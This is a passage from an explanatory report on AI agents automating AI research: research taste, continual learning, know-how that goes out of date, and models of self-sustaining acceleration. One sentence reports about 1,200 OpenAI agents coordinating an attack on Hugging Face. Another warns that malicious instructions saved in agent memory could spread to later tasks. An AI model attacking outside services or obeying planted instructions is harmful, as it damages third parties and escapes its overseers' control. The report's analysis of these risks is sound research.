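*Hyperparameter transfer* does something similar for settings such as the learning rate. The best learning rate depends on a model's size, and tuning a large model by trial and error takes too much computing. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to adjust the settings with a network's width so that the best values for a small model carry over to a large one. With Adam, a widely used training method, the learning rate for most of the internal layers should be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.008 works best for these layers in a network 256 units wide, a network 32 times as wide should use 0.008/32, or 0.00025. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much computing as the full training run.

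These methods turn part of an expert's intuition into formulas that an agent can apply, but the formulas don't cover everything. A scaling law cannot predict a software bug that appears only when thousands of chips work together, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at the tasks its developers care about. Someone still has to notice when a large run departs from the prediction and decide whether to stop it.

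### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal figures on this in September 2026.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

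OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Correcting an agent's bad conclusion would suggest that it lacked judgment, but an intervention might also just supply a missing password. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome its automated classifier could not determine. Open-ended research probably produces many of those, so the figures may overstate agents' independence in such work.

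Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a rating based on Epoch AI's automation scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is level 4, where AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic put over 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5, where AI would also have to identify the problem and put the solution into use. It based the ratings on internal messages and documents.

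The 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how good the results are. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did most of the work on two research projects, starting from a written question and with people supervising. Those projects might well count as level 4, even though the reviewers rejected the papers.

The best sign in these reports that agents are picking up undocumented know-how comes from routine engineering. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research software. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal help channels have also fallen. OpenAI calls some of this anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if agents were learning from internal code and error messages what researchers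 used to ask one another. High-level planning still makes up very little of the text OpenAI's agents produce, but this may be because they are bad at it or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

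## Learning on the job alongside human researchers

Researchers used to learn how to fix a broken experiment by asking a colleague, and they learn many other skills in much the same way. A beginner joins a more experienced researcher's project, tries things, hears what was wrong with each attempt, and gradually needs less help. An agent that worked beside researchers every day might also learn this way and pick up know-how that nobody has recorded.

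### How people acquire research taste

Human research taste combines quick hunches with knowledge of how the technology works and what the field needs. Beginners have little of either. They can learn some of it from papers, though papers mostly report successes. They learn most of it by making decisions and seeing how they turn out.

How quickly researchers learn depends on how soon they see results. They may know by the next day whether an experiment answered its question, but may wait six months to find out whether a project was a good choice. At 200 experiments a year, five years could provide 1,000 lessons about experiments but only ten about projects. The lessons about projects are also harder to interpret, because a bug can make a good idea fail and luck can make a bad one succeed. Choosing problems therefore usually takes longest to learn, and researchers often become confident in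 their choices well before they choose well.

A mentor can warn a student that a project is hopeless before the student spends six months finding out. The student learns more by guessing the mentor's answer in advance, then asking for the reasons if the guess was wrong. Restating those reasons in different words shows whether the student has understood them. Much of what a mentor knows could be put into words but hasn't been written down, and questions like these bring it out a piece at a time.

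An AI system could copy four parts of how people learn on the job: observing experienced researchers, attempting the work, receiving corrections and retaining the lessons. Agents at frontier laboratories can already do much of the first three, but retaining the lessons is harder. They can read internal code and messages, though they miss informal conversations in person. They also run experiments, and people often correct them.

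### Anthropic's test of next steps

Anthropic tested how well its models judge what a researcher should do next. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. From these, it picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.

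Each model saw only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could also see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time but make mistakes at different moments. If a tester looks only at moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will usually seem better. For this reason, Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

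A note to the article reports a check on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of all moments only if detours made up at least 68% of them:

0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50.

Anthropic's researchers presumably do not go wrong two times out of three. The check makes it less likely that the judge simply prefers suggestions written by Claude, because such a judge would also have favoured them at the strong moments.

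The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. But with only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The judge also knew only how the researcher's choice had turned out. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so a suggestion could win by avoiding a known mistake even if it would not have worked either.

The test also cannot show how the newer model improved. It may be more capable in general and have learned nothing from working beside researchers. But the method does suggest how a laboratory could turn everyday work into lessons. The laboratory could look back to find where somebody went wrong, and what that person did later often shows the correction.

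### Ways to retain a lesson

If a researcher tells an agent to distrust a result because it came from a single random seed, the agent can follow this advice for the rest of the session. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement is lost once the advice is no longer in the agent's context. To preserve the improvement, a laboratory can have the agent write a note, keep the whole session in the agent's context, or train the model further.

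Notes require few resources, people can read and correct them, and they remain usable when the laboratory switches to a new model. But they leave out whatever their writer could not put into words, as Lee objected. The agent also has to find the right note at the right time. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 essay on AI agents that work in groups, describes how Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant facts, for instance by connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

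A long context preserves the whole record, including examples of patterns that nobody has described. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents the optimistic case that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold six months of work in its context. A researcher who writes 4,000 words a day produces about 650,000 tokens in that time, which would fit in a window of a million tokens. But an agent that generates a million tokens a day would fill the same window in one day.

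Patel doubts that ever longer contexts are the solution. People seem to compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere, while a context that keeps everything just gets longer.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares long contexts with several kinds of notes. Agents worked through series of related problems in six areas, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and poker. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of the data changes format, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

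To separate learning from ability, each system also attempted every problem with no memory of the others. The gain from experience is

(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without).

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in context. It gained 18.2% when it kept only its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with notes. With a system that automatically stored and retrieved memories, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, about the same as with its full history. The most expensive system, which updated a written playbook after each problem, gained only 8.6%. Agents often stuck to early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

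Asawa and colleagues did not test systems that change the model's weights. Changing the weights could retain patterns that nobody has stated, without taking up any context. A laboratory can train a model on its stored records or, more directly, on people's replies to the model. A model can often give a better answer once it has the user's reply, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains it to give that answer without the reply. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, made models better at following instructions without making them worse at other things. A researcher's objection to a subtle inference may be harder to learn from than the replies in these ordinary conversations.

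New training can also overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain reduces this problem by dividing the work between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and mostly apart from one another, while the neocortex changes gradually. A language model spreads everything it knows across the same weights.

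It is also hard to decide how widely a lesson should apply. A researcher might tell an agent not to repeat an experiment because it is only a quick check, but a model that learned never to repeat experiments would be worse than before. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* focuses on this problem, since one reply may justify several changes that apply in different circumstances, or no lasting change at all. Somebody can edit a note that is too broad, but a bad habit in the weights is much harder to find and remove.

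### Whether experience helps with the next research task

The benchmark from Asawa and colleagues covers many kinds of work. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, focused on machine learning research, using short projects similar to those in Karpathy's autoresearch. They gave five agents nine series of three to five related tasks. The agents had to classify rows in data tables, forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic, or find the equation that produced a set of numbers.

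An agent had 30 minutes for each task. It could submit any number of solutions but had to choose one at the end, without seeing their scores on the hidden test data. In the *persistent* version, the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks in the series. In the *reset* version, it started each task without any of these. The model's weights never changed, so experience could help only through what the agent had kept in its session and files.

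Qin and colleagues compared the two versions on three measures, using a scale on which a perfect result scores 100:

- *First solution* is the score of the first valid solution the agent submits.
- *Search efficiency* is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes and counted as zero until it has a valid solution.
- *Final choice* is the score of the solution the agent selects at the end.

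Search efficiency is higher when an agent finds a good solution early. If a persistent agent reaches a score of 80 after 6 minutes and never improves, its search efficiency is 80 × 24/30, or 64. A reset agent that reaches 80 after 15 minutes gets 40, even though both finish with the same score.

This table shows how many points each agent gained on average by keeping its experience:

| Agent | First solution | Search efficiency | Final choice |
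|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. The persistent agents' best solutions were 24 points ahead on average a quarter of the way through a task, but the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points by the deadline.

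Most of the benefit came from a faster or better start. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes to produce a valid solution with experience and 18.7 without. When Qin and colleagues measured time and score gains from the first valid solution onward, experience gave no agent an advantage. In one forecasting task, for example, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the data had the same structure as in the previous task, and it adapted its earlier program. Its first solution was already better than anything the reset version found. The useful experience in this case was working code and knowledge of how to adapt it, which are among the easier kinds of know-how to carry over.

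In a separate test, Qin and colleagues checked whether written lessons help on their own. Agents forecasting energy data started each task in a new session. One group received cards that an agent had written after earlier experiments on related tasks, a second received cards from unrelated tasks, and a third received none. Each card stated a claim, the evidence for it and when it might fail.

Sonnet 4.6 finished 14.7 points higher with related cards than with none, and 14.9 points higher with unrelated cards. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. So the cards helped both agents, but not because their lessons were relevant. Perhaps any set of careful notes reminds an agent of good general practice. The test covered only four tasks, so it is weak evidence either way.

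Some individual cases look a lot like human learning. On a task about solar power, an agent got the idea from its cards that the data would follow a regular cycle. It checked the cycle's length, found that the length in the notes was wrong for these data, and corrected it. Its first forecast had less than half the error of a forecast by an agent with unrelated cards.

Claude Opus 5 overcorrected after a failure. On one task it started a large experiment immediately and had nothing to submit by the deadline. It then made a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. On the next task it trained a simple model on part of the data and made only two attempts, while the reset version made eight and got a better result. The rule may not have been the only cause, since other work running on the same computer may have slowed the agent down. A student who missed a deadline might easily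 become too cautious as well, but a supervisor would probably notice and say so.

Nobody played that role in the study, and the agents learned only from their own experiments, so the results show what an agent retains when it works alone. The tasks were also far shorter than real research projects, and for four of the five agents, each comparison uses a single pair of runs. A longer history could help more, or it could make the useful lessons harder to find among irrelevant ones.

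### What deployed systems can do

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on something closer to working under a supervisor. Over 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an agent helps a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first works out which later bug fixes matter to the team's chips. In later assignments, it reuses what it found to adapt those fixes, test them, get them through a security review and document the faults for customers.

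An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. If its first attempt fails, it learns which broad part of the work was wrong but not the exact mistake, and it can try once more. The second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested. Some of that gain may come from having another attempt rather than from the feedback. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the jobs.

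These figures reflect more than learning. A very capable agent could pass some assignments without remembering the earlier ones, and an agent that fails an early assignment is also counted as failing the later ones it never reaches. But the figures suggest that current agents would be unreliable apprentices on a long job, even when somebody tells them roughly what they did wrong.

The benchmark's developers also rank learning systems in five tiers. They place products such as Claude Cowork and Codex in the lowest tier, where fixed rules determine how an agent learns. These products do show early signs of the second tier, where the agent decides what to retain. A fourth-tier system could design its own investigation of an assigned problem, but only a fifth-tier system would choose the problems itself.

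As of 2026, deployed agents can act on a correction within a session and save notes and code to reuse later, but they do not generally update their weights from each day's work. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls their learning "entirely explicit" because it consists of text that software puts into the model's context. The essay treats an agent that updates its weights every night as a future goal.

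Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. These tests do not show that anyone has done so, but they only covered systems with fixed weights, and a laboratory could have made more progress in private.

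### One apprentice and many copies

A human apprentice learns a lot from each correction. A good student told once that a result from a single seed proves little may apply that lesson for the rest of their career, including in situations the supervisor never mentioned. Patel estimates that language models are about a millionth as sample efficient as people during training, but a laboratory can pool what many copies of a model learn.

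Suppose a human apprentice receives five corrections a day, while 1,000 researchers at a laboratory each correct their agents ten times a day, giving the model 10,000 corrections. To learn as much in a day as the apprentice, the model has to learn 1/2,000 as much from each correction. At Patel's figure of one millionth, it would need 500 days to learn what the apprentice learns in one. But his estimate is about training in general, and a model that already understands the field may need far fewer examples, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

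Many of the 10,000 corrections will also be repeats, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Hundreds of researchers may be correcting the same fault. If nine corrections in ten are repeats, the model gets 1,000 distinct lessons a day and, to keep pace with a person, has to learn 1/200 as much from each as the person would.

Pooling experience could help most with choosing projects, which people learn slowly because a researcher might see the outcomes of only two of their own projects a year. A model working alongside 1,000 such researchers could learn from 2,000 outcomes a year. This advantage mostly disappears for the largest training runs, because there are so few of them.

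The model would also learn from 1,000 supervisors, who may well disagree as often as the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study did. A human student can choose a mentor with a good record and learn how that person thinks. Training on everybody's corrections could give the model something closer to the supervisors' average taste, unless the laboratory gives more weight to those whose judgments have turned out well.

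Agents can share written findings without any training. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages on a message board. Agents that found and shared useful information came to lead the others. A bad lesson would spread just as quickly as a good one. Qin and colleagues warn that a mistaken assumption or malicious instruction saved during one task could affect many later ones.

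Agents may also learn less from working beside people as the agents improve. Anthropic says its staff have been correcting and taking over from Claude less often over the past year. The remaining corrections probably concern harder cases and may each teach more, but there are fewer of them. Researchers also increasingly take small questions to Claude instead of to colleagues. One Anthropic employee described the favours that colleagues used to do for one another as a "gift economy" and regretted each lost chance to work together. Unlike most conversations between colleagues, conversations with Claude leave a transcript that the laboratory can use for training. But the transcript contains mostly what Claude already knew, along with whatever the researcher thought to explain.

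## How fast know-how can be gained and how fast it goes out of date

A lesson about training models is useful only while laboratories still train them in roughly the same way. The OPT-175B team learned to watch a scaling factor for signs of collapse, but many later projects use a number format that does not need this factor. If AI systems speed up research, they will probably also make know-how go out of date faster, and will have to acquire new know-how quickly enough to replace it.

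### Taste as a stock

In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI progress will speed up, one commenter proposed treating research taste as a stock that grows through experiments and loses value as the field moves. On this view, taste consists of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative. These rules become less reliable as methods change, because they are applied to situations increasingly unlike the ones they came from.

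A simple equation expresses the idea:

dK/dt = L − d × K

K is the stock of useful taste, and dK/dt is how fast it changes. L is the amount a laboratory learns each year, and the d on the right is the yearly rate at which its stock goes out of date. The equation is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI research, and taste may not behave like a single quantity.

If L and d stay constant, the stock settles at the level where learning replaces what is lost, which is when L = d × K, so K = L/d. A laboratory that learns 100 units a year and loses 25% of its stock a year ends up with 100/0.25, or 400 units.

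Suppose AI systems make the field change four times as fast, so that d rises from 0.25 to 1. If the laboratory learns no faster, its stock falls towards 100/1, or 100 units, with about 210 left after one year. Learning might not speed up if the useful lessons come mainly from large training runs and the laboratory has no additional chips to run them on.

If learning also becomes four times as fast, the stock settles at 400/1 = 400 units, the same as before. The laboratory's taste is as good as before, but the laboratory has to replace most of it every year. If the speed of learning only doubles, the stock falls to 200 units.

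Where experiments are small, learning could plausibly keep up as know-how goes out of date. Coding agents already let researchers run more small experiments and get feedback sooner, and more efficient software lets the same chips run even more. But the number of full-sized training runs does not rise in the same way.

The equation also shows why a single large addition of know-how would not last. If a laboratory interviewed all its researchers and trained a model on the answers, half of the added taste would be out of date after 2.8 years at the old rate of loss, or after about eight months at the new rate.

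A single value of d is surely too simple, though, because some know-how lasts much longer than the rest. The advice to repeat an experiment with several random seeds will survive almost any change of method, while knowledge of the best data mixture may be useless within months. If most of what makes a good researcher is durable, obsolescence is a small problem. People's taste also goes out of date, so a fast-moving field favours people over AI only if people relearn faster.

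### The paradigm tax

Forethought thinks people would relearn faster than AI, at least at first. In its essay on data bottlenecks, it calls AI's resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

When AI systems roughly match a company's human researchers overall, they will be more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable, but probably much worse at learning from little data. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

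This weakness does little harm while the AI systems work with methods as well documented as the transformer. But if they invent something just as important, there will be no tutorials for it, and the existing practice environments will teach the wrong skills.

AI systems can invent a technique without understanding it well. Forethought points out that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI systems could therefore fall behind people on methods the systems invented, even if they match people on methods they inherited. New programming languages and ways of organising research would cause the same problem.

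Adding a single paper about a technique to the next model's training data would not be enough to teach the model to use it well. A laboratory would have to generate a large and varied collection of examples, which takes computing power, or find better ways for models to learn from a few. It might also pass over a promising technique because its models could not use it well. Forethought counts this as a further drawback, since it leaves fewer ideas to try.

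How much new know-how a technique requires must depend on how much it has in common with older ones. Forethought mentions mixture of experts, a modification of the transformer in which only part of the network handles each token. Most of what a model has learned about transformers still applies to it. Much less would apply to a technique that replaced neural networks altogether.

Today's agents already cope with some unfamiliar methods. OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at fixing its internal research software, which is presumably rarely described in public text. But people wrote that software with familiar tools, so this is only mild evidence that agents could cope with an entirely new paradigm.

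### Data beyond human quality

Forethought expects a second difficulty in improving the quality of training data. So far, companies have improved their data mainly by getting closer to the best that people can produce. Once AI systems surpass the best people, they have to create better examples themselves. One way is to let a model think for a long time about a problem and then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. This takes computing power that the laboratory could otherwise use for experiments.

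Forethought thinks training AI in practice environments will work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. People already build such environments around problems they could not solve themselves. The argument is weaker for research taste, because checking a research choice may require a large training run.

Forethought expects a one-time slowdown in progress when data quality passes the human level. The slowdown may be small. In many areas, companies already use data close to the best that people can produce, and if software progress in those areas has not slowed, the limit cannot matter much. Forethought also considers the possibility that data become steadily harder to improve as they approach the human level. In that case, this difficulty has already slowed past progress, and progress beyond the human level could accelerate more than forecasts suggest.

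### Whether the costs stop acceleration

Forethought concludes that both delays would make each step of an intelligence explosion take longer, but each step would still be shorter than the one before. In its example, without a bottleneck, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, these steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

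The example works because the bottleneck lengthens both steps by the same proportion, 50%. Even if it tripled the length of the second step, the first step would take 6 months and the second 3, so progress would still accelerate. The acceleration would disappear only if the second step took six times as long as it would without a bottleneck.

A milder explosion would be much easier to stop. If the two steps originally took 4 and 3.5 months, and the bottleneck again made the first 1.5 times as long, it would only have to make the second a little over 1.7 times as long to stop the explosion. The slowdown could well grow by that much, because each new paradigm takes AI systems further from anything people have written about. It could also shrink, because a laboratory that spends the extra time improving how its models learn keeps the improvement.

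The conclusion is more vulnerable to costs that take a fixed amount of time. This table extends Forethought's example by two steps, assuming that each would normally take a quarter as long as the one before:

| Step | No bottleneck | Each step 50% longer | Each step 3 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 3.25 months |
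| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 3.06 months |

Each step in the last column is shorter than the one before, so progress accelerates. But no step can take less than three months, which rules out an explosion lasting only weeks.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that we should expect waits of this kind because some parts of an experiment cannot start until others have finished. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they do not shorten that sequence. Similarly, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. A lesson that can only be learned at the end of a month-long training run takes a month to learn, however many agents are waiting for it.

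The length of the waits can change. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion are unaffected. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

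Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring how much more they achieve in a fixed time. He treats better research taste as a separate way for AI to speed up research, which makes sense because a researcher who chooses experiments well may need fewer rounds.

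### Whether sample efficiency has to come first

A reader of Forethought's essay objected that acceleration without more chips may be difficult or impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. The reader argued that keeping research taste up to date as the field advances requires learning it from few examples, but allowed that AI's other strengths might let it match human researchers substantially earlier.

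To use invented numbers, suppose a model needs 2,000 examples to judge a new technique well and its laboratory produces 100 a week, so the model takes 20 weeks to learn. If a better technique comes along every 26 weeks, the model judges each technique well only for its last six weeks. If research doubles in speed and a technique lasts only 13 weeks, it is replaced before the model learns to judge it, unless the examples also come faster. A model that needed only 200 examples would learn in two weeks and judge the technique well for the other 11.

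The natural solution is to produce more examples, which agents can do for small experiments. Agents could also think for longer about each choice of experiment, but this probably helps less and less as the thinking gets longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn tried it on TasteVal, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The reader's objection is strong for large training runs, where neither more examples nor more thinking helps much.

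Forethought gives a partial answer in its essay, arguing that AI systems can match human researchers overall while still learning less efficiently, because people would go on doing the parts of research with the least data. Without people, the AI systems would have to get through those parts with constant checking and a lot of thinking. This would slow them down considerably, but their advantages elsewhere could make up for it.

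Forethought also expects AI systems to reach human sample efficiency by the end of the explosion. They might do so through better training algorithms, more flexible learning within a model's context, AI-written training examples, or a completely new approach. Such efficiency is possible, since people have it. A learning method found inside a data centre would probably work elsewhere, because learning methods transfer better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained to play chess cannot play Go.

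This is a good argument that AI systems could eventually learn efficiently, but Forethought expects the explosion to produce most of that efficiency, and the explosion may not be able to start without it. The two could develop together, since every partial improvement in efficiency would help models keep their taste current. But Forethought says it is unclear how much more sample efficient the training of language models has become over time. Without a clear record of improvement, it is hard to be confident that faster research of the present kind would produce the efficiency needed.

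### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model gives research taste a central role once AI has automated coding. It calculates research effort as

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

so a company with twice the taste learns as much from 100 experiments as its rival does from 200.

The model rates an AI system's taste by how many standard deviations it lies above the median human researcher, and assumes that its value grows exponentially with that number. A critic calculated that this would make the ideas of a researcher nine standard deviations above the median about 50 times as good, and doubted that anyone could know this. The assumption rests partly on a survey with 12 responses. The model does cap taste, and treats exponential growth as an approximation for roughly the human range.

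In the model, AI systems replace the researchers with the worst taste first, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains, human or AI. This average therefore rises slowly at first and faster later. The model largely leaves out the possibility that people and AI systems judge better together than either would alone.

Research effort then improves software efficiency, S, which measures how much a laboratory gets from the same hardware:

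growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The number β measures how much harder research becomes as the software improves. More efficient software has the same effect as more computing power for training, so the next AI system has better taste. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of this effective computing power. If the hardware and the number of experiments stay fixed, research effort is proportional to S^*m*, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(*m* − β).

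When *m* is greater than β, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity because better taste is enough to cause it. If *m* is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before (2^(−0.2)). If *m* is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

In this setup, the effective computing power that went into an AI model determines its taste, so that taste never goes out of date. β covers everything that makes research harder, so it might include some of the difficulty that a changing field creates. But the setup has no equivalent of the *d* in the stock equation, and it would not capture a temporary loss of taste after a paradigm change.

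Other forecasts, such as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), do not treat research taste as a separate skill from software engineering. METR's note criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on uncertain inputs. One of these, how fast the length of tasks AI can do will grow, can move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model needs fewer such guesses, but it cannot show what would happen if AI improved quickly at coding but not at research taste.

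### Putting TasteVal's results into the model

Forecasters had based their assumptions about taste on expert judgment. TasteVal offers a measurement instead, so Jaffe and Sherburn tried it in the AI Futures Model.

Since GPT-5.2, models' compute multipliers have doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a developer of the AI Futures Model, had chosen inputs that imply a doubling about every 8 points.

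Replacing his figure with 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the share of simulations in which it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It depends on several assumptions:

- Per ECI point, taste improves as fast in frontier research as on TasteVal, where each task uses one chip and has a quick, reliable score.
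- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the parts it does.
- Kokotajlo's other inputs, as of 16 August 2026, are sound.

The third assumption is especially doubtful. Agents have done well at improving a given score, but much less well at judging research proposals or carrying out open-ended projects.

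The new figure is also less precise than the change from 51% to 88% suggests. Its 95% interval is 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of 8. TasteVal gives some reason to expect taste to improve faster than he assumed, but it does not rule out his figure.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach to the same problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory added no more people or chips.

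The process is a loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the loop returns more than went in:

return to research × extra effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The last term is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, based on estimates that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. At that return, effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to maintain the same rate of progress.

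So an extra 4.5 ECI points must more than double research effort. Each point must then add more than 1/6.5, or 0.154, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as about 15% more research productivity. One ECI point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the actual effect is very rough. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is an increase in log productivity of (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09, per point. An extra 4.5 points would then raise research effort by about 48%, well short of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but that the effect per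 point has been growing.

In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors call these numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They are right to be cautious, because one estimate cited in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to 0.073, below the estimated 0.09.

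Some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs, so they would be worth less if computing power stopped growing. Forethought suggests that progress might then be half as fast, which would double the threshold to about 0.31.

The loop could also weaken after a promising start. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by

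1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, A is 0.5. If AI can improve only the second, making it 100 times as efficient raises A to 0.99, and no further improvement to it can take A past 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. If AI systems lacked the know-how for that harder work, there could be a burst of progress that dies out. But they also note that AI skilled at narrow optimisation might happen to discover a far more sample-efficient way of learning, which could restart broader progress.

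### Adding taste to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work. In their model, more capable AI helps only by making AI researchers more productive per unit of computing power. The effect per ECI point is γ (the return to researcher quality) multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. They estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect, in which better taste gets more out of each experiment. On TasteVal, this doubles every 4.6 ECI points. Growth at a steady rate *r* doubles a quantity after ln 2/*r* points, so the rate is

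ln 2/4.6 = 0.693/4.6 ≈ 0.151 per ECI point.

The 0.151 cannot simply be added to the earlier estimate of 0.09 to give 0.24, which would be far above the threshold of 0.154. First, the 0.151 describes how much more a laboratory gets from its experiments, so it counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. Second, the 0.09 comes from engineers' reports of their overall productivity, which may already include the benefit of better-chosen experiments.

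Jaffe and Sherburn instead build up the total from the shares of spending. Their condition amounts to

γ × share spent on AI researchers + 0.151 × share spent on AI-directed experiments > 0.154

This still assumes that γ does not already include any experimental taste. The table works out two cases with γ at 0.25:

| Human researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | Total | Above 0.154? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
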